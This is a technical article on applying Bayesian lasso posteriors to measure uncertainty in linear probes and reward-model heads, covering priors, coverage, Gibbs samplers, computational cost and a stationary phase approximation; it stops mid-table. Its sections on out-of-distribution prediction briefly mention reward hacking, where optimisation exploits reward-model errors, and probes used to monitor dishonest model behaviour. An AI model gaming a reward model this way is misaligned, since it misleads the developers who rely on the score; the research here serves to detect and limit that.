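# Bayesian lasso posteriors as a measure of uncertainty in reward models and linear probes

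## Probes and reward models as regressions, and what uncertainty about them means

To predict the next word, a large language model turns text into long vectors of numbers called activations. Two common AI safety tools apply a linear formula to those vectors. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to read out some property, such as whether an email is spam or whether the model is giving a dishonest answer. A reward model scores candidate answers by how much people would prefer them. Its last layer, the reward head, computes the score as a weighted sum of activations, and developers train a language model to raise that score. In their standard forms, both tools return a single number without an error bar.

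The Bayesian lasso is one way to compute the error bar. It is a linear regression with a double-exponential prior on each coefficient β, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|β|), so small coefficients are more plausible than large ones before seeing the data. The posterior mode is the lasso estimate, a standard tool of sparse regression, and the full posterior gives a range for every coefficient and prediction.

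### The two regressions

Write x for an activation vector with p entries and y for a label that equals 1 or 0. A logistic probe sets

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(βᵀx), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where β holds one coefficient per activation. Training picks the β that minimises the logistic loss: the sum, over the labelled examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the true label. For a graded label, such as a rating, squared loss takes its place, which corresponds to y = βᵀx + ε with Gaussian noise ε.

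Every token of a text has its own activation vector, so fitting a probe requires choosing how to get a single x from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 binary classification tasks and used the last token. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also tried the mean, the maximum and a weighted average over the whole text. This choice comes before the regression, so a posterior over β does not include uncertainty about it.

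For a reward model, let z be the vector of last-layer activations for a prompt together with one answer. The head computes r = θᵀz. Nobody observes r itself. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model links their choices to the rewards: the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. With z⁺ for the preferred answer and z⁻ for the rejected one, that probability is

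σ(θᵀz⁺ − θᵀz⁻) = σ(θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻)).

This is the probe's formula with z⁺ − z⁻ in place of x and θ in place of β. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe reward learning with a linear head as a logistic regression on feature differences. Every label equals 1, and the regression has no intercept.

Comparisons determine rewards only relative to one another, because adding ten to every reward changes no probability. A feature that takes the same value for both answers, for instance because it depends only on the prompt, cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the comparisons provide no evidence about its coefficient. The choice of where to put zero therefore affects an interval for the reward of a single answer, but not an interval for the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

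Developers usually train the whole network along with the head, as Liu and colleagues note. In the regression view, the network is already trained, so z is fixed and only θ is unknown.

### How many labels, how many features

Let n be the number of labels, p the number of features and s the sparsity, the number of coefficients that are truly nonzero. When the features are raw activations, p is the width of the network, which is 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary has tens of thousands of features or more, and researchers usually keep those whose average value differs most between the two classes.

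The number of labels varies far more. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied a developer who has many examples of good behaviour and a handful of verified examples of bad behaviour. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) states that labelled conversations are so scarce for the concepts that matter to monitoring that most probe builders ask a language model to write them. Preference data are more plentiful. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses three public preference sets. Duan, Rong and colleagues drew samples of two sizes from a fourth set for their main comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

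| Setting | Labels (n) | Features (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for rare behaviour (Tyagi and Heimersheim) | 1 to 10 positive examples against 340 or 1,750 negative | raw activations, or 1,024 autoencoder features |
| Probes for 113 assorted concepts (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 2 to 1,024 | raw activations, or 16 to 128 features from dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million |
| Monitors trained mostly on synthetic text (*Coverage, Not Difficulty*) | 80 to 590 | raw activations |
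| Reward models (*RewardUQ*) | about 62,000, 77,000 or 273,000 pairs | last-layer activations |
| Sparse reward model (Duan and colleagues) | 40,000 or 400,000 pairs | 1,024 learned factors |

A probe with 590 labels on 4,096 activations has at least 3,506 directions in which β can change without changing any training prediction, and only the prior limits β in those directions. Some direction will also almost always separate the two classes perfectly, so the unpenalized logistic loss has no minimum at any finite β. The posterior therefore depends heavily on the prior, and scarce labels make the prior hard to tune. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the strength of their penalty in advance for their main results, because a developer with three positive examples cannot spare one for validation. The prior matters less for a reward head of the same width trained on 62,000 pairs, which has about fifteen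 pairs per coefficient.

Nobody knows the sparsity s of a real concept. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that a few autoencoder features would encode each concept, but their probes improved as they used more features. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, because a concept that matches one autoencoder feature exactly can still be spread over thousands of raw activations.

### Posterior, coverage and noise in a small example

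Suppose a feature takes the value 1 in each of four texts, and a person rates the hostility of each text on a scale centred at zero. Each rating equals the feature's coefficient β plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the four ratings average 0.75. The likelihood, which is the probability density of these ratings as a function of β, peaks at 0.75. The prior describes which values of β were plausible before seeing the ratings; a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The resulting posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.45. Its central 95%, from −0.28 to 1.48, is a 95% credible interval for β. In a regression with many coefficients, the interval for one of them comes from its posterior marginal, the distribution that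 remains after integrating out the others.

A credible interval is computed from one dataset and one prior, but its coverage is defined over repeated datasets. Coverage is the fraction of intervals that contain the true β when β is held fixed and the interval is recomputed from fresh ratings many times. In this example, coverage is 97% if the true value is 0. It is about 76% if the true value is 3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero without changing the interval's width. Averaged over true values drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. The intervals are calculated correctly in all three cases. In a sparse problem, with many zeros and a few large effects, average coverage can therefore be good even when coverage of the large effects is poor, and those effects are usually the reason for running the regression.

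Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and coverage is calibration applied to intervals. Of the texts that a calibrated probe gives a 70% chance of being spam, about 70% are spam. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed on held-out labeled data by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each bin. Coverage of a coefficient or a reward is harder to check on real data because the true value is unknown, so most evidence has to come from theory and simulation. A reward model that gives the first answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated if the answers come in random order, even though its predictions contain no information about which answer is better.

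More ratings would narrow the posterior in the example, to a standard deviation of 0.1 after 99 ratings. The forecast for the next rating would hardly improve, because its variance is the posterior variance plus the noise variance, which is 0.2 + 1 after four ratings and 0.01 + 1 after 99. The posterior variance measures epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited data. The remaining 1 is noise in the labels themselves, also called aleatoric uncertainty.

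Epistemic uncertainty and label noise are easy to confuse when labels are yes-or-no. Suppose a reward model gives a 50% preference probability to a pair of answers. If the posterior is concentrated at 50%, meaning the answers are equally good, the whole label variance of 0.25 is noise. If the posterior is split evenly between true probabilities of 10% and 90%, the average and total variance are the same, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic, and a few more labels could remove most of that part. *RewardUQ* points out that any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic under the Bradley-Terry model, because the reward is a fixed function and only the label is random. This assumes that annotators share one reward function. If they differ in values or expertise, more comparisons from the same group will not remove the disagreement.

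### Whose uncertainty, about what

An interpretability researcher wants to know the coefficients of individual features. In a typical case, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses a sparse logistic regression to predict when a language model is wrong, and identifies the predictive features by their non-zero weights. An interval on each weight would help show whether a new sample might have selected different features. Individual weights can be hard to estimate even when predictions are precise. If two features have nearly the same values across the training texts, the data determine the sum of their coefficients but leave the split between them uncertain, so both intervals can be wide.

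Someone who pays for labels cares about predictions on inputs from the same pool as the training data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a reward head of about 512 parameters and uses its spread to choose which pairs people should label. The approximation is a Gaussian centred at the posterior mode, with covariance equal to the inverse curvature there. Only epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce, is useful for choosing pairs, because another label on two equally good answers would be as random as a coin flip. The information that one comparison adds about the head's parameters θ is σ(1 − σ) times the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where σ is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred. A pair with a predicted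 probability of 99% therefore adds about a twenty-fifth as much information as a 50% pair with the same feature difference.

Optimising a language model against a reward requires something harder still, which is prediction for inputs unlike the training data. Optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answers that no annotator compared, where a high score may reflect an error in the reward model. Several proposals therefore lower or discard rewards with wide intervals. Deployed probes also meet unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied their email-spam probes to text messages, the benefit of extra negative examples mostly vanished. With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.093 on email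 but lowered it by 0.031 on text messages. Hardware is a smaller worry, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing batch size and numerical precision did not harm probes on a fixed prompt.

A linear model's posterior gives wider intervals for some unfamiliar inputs. In Gaussian regression, if the weights have posterior covariance Σ, the epistemic variance of the prediction at a new input x is xᵀΣx, which is large when x points in a direction along which the training inputs hardly varied. But if the new texts have activations similar to those in the training data and the relation between activation and label has changed, the interval stays narrow even though the prediction is wrong.

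### Three questions, and the evidence so far

Whether to trust any of these intervals depends on whether the approximation matches the exact posterior, whether the exact posterior is calibrated, and whether the linear model describes the network. The hostility example used the exact posterior, but its intervals still covered a large effect only 76% of the time. An accurate approximation of a badly calibrated posterior is badly calibrated too. A better prior would not have helped if hostility did not rise linearly with the feature.

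As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put a Bayesian-lasso posterior on a probe or reward head. Probe builders routinely use the lasso penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues used it for their autoencoder probes, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to the same 113 tasks, but all three work with the point estimate.

For reward heads, the closest model to the Bayesian lasso is that of Duan and colleagues. They place an exponential prior, the positive half of a double-exponential, on 1,024 non-negative head weights. They fit an approximate posterior by variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. They learn the features at the same time, and they favour the weight on the prior term that gave the best average accuracy, so the width of the fitted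 distribution partly reflects this tuning. Their evaluation mainly measures accuracy and resistance to reward hacking, rather than whether a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time.

Bayesian work on probes has mostly used priors other than the lasso's. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) fits Bayesian regressions with a Gaussian prior from each layer of a language model to the next, then uses the resulting likelihoods in a sparse regression that predicts whether the model answered correctly. This beat the model's own top answer probability on three of four models, but improved only slightly on a sparse regression on the raw activations, so most of the gain came from the activations rather than the Bayesian step. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) separates a probe's epistemic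 uncertainty from the fuzziness of the concept, using a distribution over classifiers that is not sparse. The earlier *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) uses Gaussian and Dirichlet priors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives non-Bayesian confidence intervals for a linear reward, but these hold as the number of comparisons grows without limit, so they are poorly suited to a probe with 80 labels.

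The evidence on how well the Bayesian lasso measures uncertainty in probes and reward models is indirect. It comes from the statistical theory of the method in ordinary linear regression and from tests of other kinds of posterior on real networks. The theory gives reason for caution. In *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014), Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart accept the lasso as a good estimator but call the full posterior behind it "a useless object".

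## The double-exponential prior and the posterior it gives

The lasso estimate is only the posterior's highest point, and most of the probability can lie elsewhere, so Castillo and colleagues can accept the estimate and still reject the posterior. The whole posterior for one coefficient can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic, but thousands of coefficients need a sampling algorithm, and the computation this requires limits who can use the exact posterior on a probe.

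### The model and its mode

Collect the n labels in a vector y and the n activation vectors in the rows of a matrix X, and centre both so that the model needs no intercept. The model is y = Xβ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, put this prior on the coefficients:

p(β | σ) = ∏ⱼ (λ / 2σ) exp(−λ|βⱼ| / σ).

With σ = 1, this is the double-exponential prior in its simplest form. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking logarithms gives

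log p(β | y, σ) = −‖y − Xβ‖² / (2σ²) − (λ/σ) Σⱼ|βⱼ| + constant.

Maximising this expression is the same as minimising ‖y − Xβ‖² + 2σλ Σⱼ|βⱼ|, which is the lasso criterion with penalty 2σλ. So for a given σ, the posterior mode is the lasso estimate.

The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero because |βⱼ| has a corner there. Moving a coefficient even slightly away from zero lowers the log prior by λ/σ per unit, so the posterior maximum stays at zero unless the log likelihood rises faster than that. But the posterior probability that βⱼ equals zero is zero for any dataset, because the posterior is a continuous density, which gives no probability to a single point. An interpretability researcher can compute the probability that a coefficient is smaller than, say, 0.01 in magnitude, but cannot use this model to determine whether the feature is irrelevant.

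Park and Casella divide by σ because the posterior can otherwise have two peaks when σ is unknown. In their example with ten labels and one feature, omitting the division produces one peak near β = 5 with a noise variance of 1/8, where the feature explains nearly all the variation in the labels. The other peak is near β = 0 with a noise variance of 26/9, where all the variation is noise. Two peaks slow down a sampler and make any single estimate hard to interpret.

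### One coefficient in full

Suppose there is one observation, y = 1, of a coefficient β, with noise variance 1 and λ = 1. The posterior is

p(β | y) ∝ exp(−½(1 − β)² − |β|).

For positive β, the exponent simplifies to −½β² plus a constant, so the posterior has the shape of the right half of a normal distribution centred at 0. For negative β, the exponent is −½β² + 2β plus the same constant, so the posterior has the shape of the tail below zero of a normal distribution centred at 2. The two pieces have the same height at zero but different slopes.

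Without the shared constant, the right-hand piece has area √(π/2) = 1.253 and the left-hand piece has area e²√(2π)Φ(−2) = 0.421, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability that β is positive is therefore 1.253/1.675 = 0.748. The right-hand piece has mean 0.798 and the left-hand piece has mean −0.373, so the posterior mean is 0.748 × 0.798 − 0.252 × 0.373 = 0.503. The posterior standard deviation is also 0.748, by coincidence.

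The density rises until zero and falls after it, so the mode is exactly 0. The lasso would therefore drop this feature, even though the posterior odds are three to one that its effect is positive. Only 1.2% of the posterior probability lies within 0.01 of zero.

A Laplace approximation needs the curvature of the log posterior at the mode. In this example, the slope is 2 just to the left of zero and 0 just to the right, so the second derivative does not exist. One way around this is to ignore the prior's corner and use the curvature of the likelihood, which is 1. The result is a poor match:

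| | Exact posterior | Gaussian at the mode, corner ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1 |
| Probability that β is positive | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Central 95% interval | −0.84 to 2.13 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

Rounding off the corner by replacing |β| with the smooth function √(β² + δ²) can be worse. For an observation of 0.5, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.70, but the Gaussian at the mode has a standard deviation of 0.12 when δ = 0.01 and 0.012 when δ = 0.0001. As δ shrinks, the smooth prior approaches the real one and the Gaussian keeps narrowing, while the exact posterior hardly changes.

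The approximation works well for coefficients far from zero. An observation of 5 gives a mode of 4 and leaves almost no probability below zero, so the posterior is very nearly a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. But a sparse fit puts most of its coefficients at zero, where the approximation fails.

### Sampling many coefficients

With p coefficients, the posterior has a separate Gaussian piece for each combination of signs, and the pieces meet wherever a coefficient is zero. *Bayesian lasso regression* (Hans, 2009) characterises the posterior directly in this way. A probe on 4,096 activations has 2^4096 pieces, too many to integrate one by one. Researchers usually draw a long sequence of coefficient vectors from the posterior instead and compute intervals from the draws.

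Park and Casella's sampler depends on rewriting the prior as a scale mixture, which is a normal distribution whose variance is itself random:

(λ/2) exp(−λ|β|) = ∫₀^∞ N(β; 0, s) (λ²/2) exp(−λ²s/2) ds.

The right-hand side describes drawing a variance s from an exponential distribution with mean 2/λ², then drawing β from a normal distribution with that variance. Small variances produce the sharp peak at zero, and the occasional large variance produces the tails. With σ included, βⱼ has variance σ²sⱼ.

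If the sⱼ were known, the prior would be Gaussian and the posterior would be too. A Gibbs sampler takes advantage of this by drawing each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others. Over many cycles, the values it visits follow the joint posterior. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the sⱼ, and let A = XᵀX + D⁻¹. One cycle has three steps:

1. Draw all the coefficients together from a Gaussian with mean A⁻¹Xᵀy and covariance σ²A⁻¹. The mean is a ridge regression estimate with its own penalty, 1/sⱼ, on each squared coefficient.
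2. Draw σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape (n − 1 + p)/2 and scale (‖y − Xβ‖² + βᵀD⁻¹β)/2.
3. For each j, draw 1/sⱼ from an inverse-Gaussian distribution with mean λσ/|βⱼ| and shape λ².

In the one-coefficient example, σ is fixed at 1, so step 2 drops out. Starting from s = 2, A equals 1.5, and step 1 draws β from a normal distribution with mean and variance both 0.67. If the draw is 0.5, step 3 draws 1/s from an inverse-Gaussian distribution with mean 2. If that draw is 2, the next β comes from a normal distribution with mean and variance both 0.33. After many cycles, the draws of β average 0.50, and three-quarters of them are positive.

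The lasso estimate is the mode of the posterior of β alone. Rajaratnam, Roberts and colleagues (2015) point out in *Lasso Regression* that adding the variances as unknowns shifts the mode by a distance proportional to σ². A program that maximises over coefficients and variances together will therefore not return the lasso estimate.

λ must also be chosen. Park and Casella either use maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the observed labels most probable, or put a gamma prior on λ² and draw it as a fourth step in the sampler. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, maximum likelihood gave λ = 0.24 and the gamma prior gave a posterior median of 0.28. The two methods gave practically identical coefficient intervals. All the lasso estimates fell well inside the 95% credible intervals, while four of the ten least-squares estimates fell outside. The two methods are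 less likely to agree this closely for a probe with 80 labels and thousands of features, because the labels contain much less information about λ.

### Why the chains slow down

Each draw depends on the one before, so 10,000 cycles can give only as much information as far fewer independent draws. Rajaratnam and Sparks (2015) proved in *MCMC-Based Inference in the Era of Big Data* that, for a Gibbs sampler with a Gaussian prior, the distance between the distribution of the draws and the posterior shrinks by a factor of p/(n + p − 2) per cycle. They did not derive an exact rate for the lasso, but in their simulations, with n and p between 10 and 100, the correlation between successive draws of σ² was close to the same ratio.

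If the ratio also holds at larger sizes, a probe with 4,096 activations needs about 34 cycles to reduce the distance a hundredfold when it has 590 labels, and about 240 when it has 80. A probe with 80 labels and 65,000 autoencoder features needs about 3,800 cycles, and a reward head with 4,096 activations and 62,000 preference pairs needs two.

The slowdown comes from the dependence between σ and the size of the coefficients. Under the prior, |βⱼ| has mean σ/λ. The average of |βⱼ| over 4,096 coefficients stays within a few percent of that mean, because its relative standard deviation is 1/√4096, or 1.6%. σ and the overall size of the coefficients therefore nearly determine each other. When labels are scarce, the data do little to weaken this dependence, so updating σ and the coefficients in turn produces very small steps.

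A chain that has not converged can still estimate the posterior mean well, because the coefficients deviate from the mean in freely varying directions even when their distance from it changes too slowly. Rajaratnam and Sparks warn that credible intervals can then be too narrow or too wide while a plot of any single coefficient over the cycles looks normal. When a probe's posterior is sampled to get intervals, the usual plots of the coefficients can therefore miss this error, but plots of σ² reveal it.

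*Scalable Bayesian shrinkage and uncertainty quantification for high-dimensional regression* (Rajaratnam, Sparks and colleagues, 2017) fixed most of this by changing one step. The sampler draws σ² given only the variances sⱼ, with the coefficients integrated out, and then draws the coefficients given both. The new distribution for σ² is still inverse-gamma, with shape (n − 1)/2 and scale yᵀ(I − XA⁻¹Xᵀ)y/2. With 10 labels and 1,325 features, the original shape is 667, so each draw of σ² has a relative standard deviation of about 4%. The new shape is 4.5, which raises the relative standard deviation to about 63%. The change adds negligible computation, because step 1 already needs the inverse of A.

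Both samplers ran for 10,000 cycles on three datasets. The effective sample size in the table is the number of independent draws of σ² that would be as informative as the sampler's draws.

| Data | n | p | Effective sample size, original | Effective sample size, two-block | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 120 | 200 | 1,240 | 4,160 | 3.4× |
| Infrared spectroscopy | 40 | 700 | 225 | 7,790 | 34.6× |
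| Communities and crime | 10 | 1,325 | 29 | 10,000 | 344.8× |

The gains are largest when features far outnumber labels, as they do for most probes. Both samplers target the exact posterior, so the two-block version reaches it sooner but does not make it better calibrated. Each cycle was still slow, and the crime data took about 90 minutes on a 2.6 GHz machine.

### Drawing one coefficient at a time

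Hans's samplers don't use the random variances. His standard sampler draws each coefficient in turn from its exact distribution given the others, which is a pair of truncated normals as in the one-coefficient example. His orthogonal sampler works in rotated coordinates. Rajaratnam and colleagues note that both need at least as many labels as features, because they require XᵀX to be invertible. That rules them out for nearly every probe on raw activations. Rajaratnam and colleagues add that the standard sampler can perform poorly when features are highly correlated, and that the orthogonal one needs a great deal of computation when p is large.

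Davoudabadi, Tidswell and colleagues (2025), in *The Lasso Distribution*, removed the restriction on n and made the individual draws numerically reliable. They name the distribution of a single coefficient the Lasso distribution, with density

p(x) ∝ exp(−½ax² + bx − c|x|).

For coefficient j, a = ‖Xⱼ‖²/σ², b = Xⱼᵀrⱼ/σ² and c = λ/σ, where Xⱼ is the feature's column of X and rⱼ is the labels minus the contributions of all the other features. The one-coefficient example has a = b = c = 1. The mode is zero if |b| ≤ c, and otherwise it is (|b| − c)/a with the sign of b. The standard coordinate-descent algorithm for the lasso sets each coefficient to this mode in turn. The sampler also goes through the coefficients in turn, but draws each value at random instead. The draw does not require XᵀX to be invertible, because a is positive for any feature that varies.

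The moments have closed forms, and so does the inverse distribution function, which converts a single uniform random number into a draw. In practice, the difficulty is rounding error, because the formulas contain ratios of normal tail areas to normal densities, which can overflow for large arguments. Davoudabadi and colleagues compute these ratios with a rational approximation accurate to about eleven significant figures.

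They compared this sampler with a version of Park and Casella's, using 1,000 warm-up draws and 5,000 further draws on a laptop. The last two columns show the median effective sample size of the coefficients as a share of the draws.

| Data | n | p | Time, joint draw | Time, one at a time | Effective share, joint draw | Effective share, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes with interactions | 442 | 55 | 3.0 s | 1.2 s | 78% | 26% |
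| Kakadu with interactions | 1,827 | 252 | 388.1 s | 5.1 s | 86% | 19% |
| Crime | 2,215 | 98 | 6.2 s | 0.5 s | 87% | 3% |

Updating coefficients one at a time makes each cycle much faster, but successive draws are more alike. The new sampler produced 17 times as many effective coefficient draws per second on the Kakadu data, but only about 0.8 times as many on the diabetes data and 0.4 times as many on the crime data. Correlated features are a likely reason for the lower ratios, because a sampler that moves one coefficient at a time can shift weight between two near-duplicate features only in small steps. Language-model activations are often correlated, so the crime result may better indicate how the sampler would perform on probes. All three datasets have more labels than features, so they don't test whether the sampler is faster when features outnumber labels, as they do for most probes.

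### The cost of one cycle

Step 1 of Park and Casella's cycle factorises a p × p matrix, which takes on the order of p³ operations. When labels are scarce, a matrix identity lets the sampler draw a coefficient vector from the Gaussian prior and then correct it to fit the labels by solving only n equations, which takes about n²p operations. *rfBLT* (2025), a forecasting method built on the Bayesian lasso, uses a separate rule for the coefficient draw once features outnumber labels two to one. Drawing the coefficients one at a time takes about p × min(n, p) operations.

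The table applies these formulas to a probe with 590 labels, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | p = 4,096 activations | p = 65,000 autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint draw, p³ | 69 billion | 275 trillion |
| Joint draw through n equations, n²p | 1.4 billion | 23 billion |
| One coefficient at a time, np | 2.4 million | 38 million |

On a workstation that performs a trillion operations per second on large matrices, 10,000 cycles for 4,096 activations take about 11 minutes by the p³ route and 14 seconds by solving the n equations. For 65,000 features, the p³ route takes about a month and its matrix alone fills 34 gigabytes, while solving the n equations takes about four minutes. One-at-a-time draws use far fewer operations, but they run in sequence and make poor use of such hardware. At a billion operations per second, 10,000 cycles of these draws take about six minutes for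 the 65,000 features, and more cycles are needed because the draws are more correlated.

These figures assume graded labels with Gaussian noise. For yes-or-no labels, Polson and colleagues' sampler for logistic regression adds a random weight for each label, so that the coefficients can again be drawn from a Gaussian. The weights change in every cycle, so the sampler has to recompute the weighted version of XᵀX each time, which takes on the order of np² operations. For a reward head with 4,096 activations and 62,000 preference pairs, this is about a trillion operations per cycle, fifteen times as many as the factorisation takes. Ten thousand cycles would take about three hours.

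Recent software can fit models of these sizes. *Fast High-Dimensional Gibbs Samplers for Bayesian Lasso Regression*, a 2026 R package by several of the researchers behind the Lasso distribution, fits tens of thousands of features in seconds to minutes, according to its CRAN page. In *Spectral Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Bayesian Sparse Regression*, Chin, Ding and Nishimura (2026) fitted a logistic regression with 17,848 features to 1,980 labels, using the horseshoe prior, which has heavier tails than the double-exponential.

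Sampling is therefore practical for a single probe but slow for a large survey. Fitting probes on the full dictionary for the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, at four minutes each, would take about seven hours for one layer, or nine days for all layers of a 32-layer model. Selecting only 128 features in advance makes each fit take very little time, but the resulting intervals leave out uncertainty about which features to keep. Approximations that need no sampling, such as the stationary phase approximation, could make it practical to keep the whole dictionary.

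## Approximating posterior marginals without sampling

A sampler needs thousands of cycles because the posterior's normalising integral has no closed form. Michoel (2017), in *Analytic solution and stationary phase approximation for the Bayesian lasso*, rewrote that integral so that an approximation around a single point works despite the prior's corner at zero. The method computes the posterior mean of every coefficient with as much computation as a few sampling cycles. Computing the posterior marginal of a chosen coefficient takes more. Michoel assumes Gaussian noise, but probes and reward heads usually have yes-or-no labels. For those, the main fast alternatives are variational inference and expectation propagation.

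### Removing the corner

Michoel writes the posterior as exp(−τH(β)) divided by a constant, where

H(β) = βᵀCβ − 2wᵀβ + 2μ Σⱼ|βⱼ|.

With standardised data, C = XᵀX/(2n) contains half the correlations among the features, and w = Xᵀy/(2n) contains half the correlations between features and labels. The penalty strength is μ. τ = n/σ², called an inverse temperature in physics, increases with more labels and decreases with more noise. As τ increases with μ fixed, the posterior concentrates around the lasso estimate. In the earlier notation, λ = 2τμσ.

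The constant is the integral of exp(−τH(β)) over all p coefficients, written Z. Its integrand is a Gaussian factor from the likelihood times a factor with corners from the prior. A Fourier transform rewrites a function as a mixture of waves with frequencies k, and Parseval's identity lets the product of two transforms replace the product of the original functions inside the integral. The transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian. The transform of the prior factor for one coefficient is

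∫ exp(−γ|β|) exp(−ikβ) dβ = 2γ/(k² + γ²),

which is smooth everywhere. After a rescaling of the frequencies,

Z = (πτ)^(−p/2) det(C)^(−1/2) ∫ exp(−τ(k − iw)ᵀC⁻¹(k − iw)) ∏ⱼ μ/(kⱼ² + μ²) dk.

The new integral still has p dimensions, and its integrand oscillates because the exponent is complex. But the integrand is smooth, so a Taylor expansion can approximate it near any point.

### Finding a usable saddle point

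Substituting u = −ik turns the integrand, apart from constants, into

exp(τ(u − w)ᵀC⁻¹(u − w)) ∏ⱼ 1/(μ² − uⱼ²),

with each uⱼ running along the imaginary axis. The stationary phase approximation shifts this path until it passes through a saddle point, where the integrand is highest along the path and lowest across it. A Gaussian around the saddle then replaces the integrand. Cauchy's theorem allows the shift as long as the path does not cross a pole, which is a point where the integrand is infinite.

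The exponential factor has its saddle at u = w, and the poles are at uⱼ = ±μ. If every |wⱼ| is below μ, the path can reach the saddle, but the lasso then sets every coefficient to zero and there is little to analyse. Once a feature correlates with the labels strongly enough that |wⱼ| exceeds μ, the path has to cross a pole to reach the saddle.

Michoel moves the poles into the exponent. Because 1/(μ² − u²) equals exp(−ln(μ² − u²)), the function in the exponent becomes

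(u − w)ᵀC⁻¹(u − w) − (1/τ) Σⱼ ln(μ² − uⱼ²).

The logarithmic term goes to infinity as uⱼ approaches ±μ, so it keeps the saddle away from the poles. Optimisation software uses the same device, called a log barrier, to keep a solution within its constraints. Michoel proves that the new function has exactly one saddle point û with every |ûⱼ| below μ, and that this point is real. It solves one equation per coefficient:

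(μ² − ûⱼ²) [C⁻¹(w − û)]ⱼ = ûⱼ/τ.

The vector β̂ = C⁻¹(w − û) is the approximate posterior mean. Rearranging gives û = w − Cβ̂, so in a pure lasso ûⱼ is half the covariance between feature j and the residuals. With the other coefficients fixed, the equation for β̂ⱼ is cubic, and only one of its roots keeps |ûⱼ| below μ. The algorithm starts from the lasso estimate and solves these cubics in turn without inverting C, typically converging in 5 to 10 passes.

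When τ is very large, the right-hand side vanishes, so either β̂ⱼ is zero or ûⱼ equals ±μ, which is the condition that defines the lasso estimate. When τ is close to zero, û is also close to zero, and β̂ becomes C⁻¹w, the ridge or least-squares estimate. Intermediate values of τ give estimates between the two.

### Marginals and predictions as ratios

Integrating the Gaussian around the saddle gives

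Z ≈ (μ/√τ)^p exp(τ(w − û)ᵀC⁻¹(w − û)) / (√det(C + D) ∏ⱼ √(μ² + ûⱼ²)),

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries τ(μ² − ûⱼ²)²/(μ² + ûⱼ²).

To get the marginal of βⱼ, fix it at a value b and integrate over the other coefficients. That integral has the same form as Z, with one dimension fewer and with w shifted in proportion to b. Writing it as Z₋ⱼ(b),

p(βⱼ = b) = exp(−τ(Cⱼⱼb² − 2wⱼb + 2μ|b|)) Z₋ⱼ(b)/Z.

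The first factor retains the exact corner at b = 0, which a Gaussian approximation of the marginal cannot reproduce. Repeating the calculation over a grid of b values gives the marginal and hence a credible interval. The predictive density of a graded label y for a new input x is also a ratio of two such integrals, with xxᵀ/(2n) added to C and yx/(2n) added to w in the numerator. The predictive mean is approximately xᵀβ̂.

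Michoel warns that the saddle-point formula alone is not accurate enough for higher moments. The posterior variance therefore has no short formula like the one for the mean, and computing an error bar requires the whole marginal.

### Accuracy on one coefficient

The earlier example with one observation y = 1 corresponds to C = w = μ = 1 and τ = 1/2. The saddle equation (1 − û²)(1 − û) = 2û has the root û = 0.311, so the formula gives a posterior mean of 0.689, while the exact mean is 0.503. At τ = 50, the formula gives 0.097 and the exact mean is 0.077.

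When w = μ, the coefficient is at the lasso threshold, where it is about to become nonzero. The table shows results on either side of this threshold for τ = 50 and C = μ = 1.

| w | Lasso estimate | Exact mean | Formula's mean | Error, in posterior standard deviations | Formula's Z / exact Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0128 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
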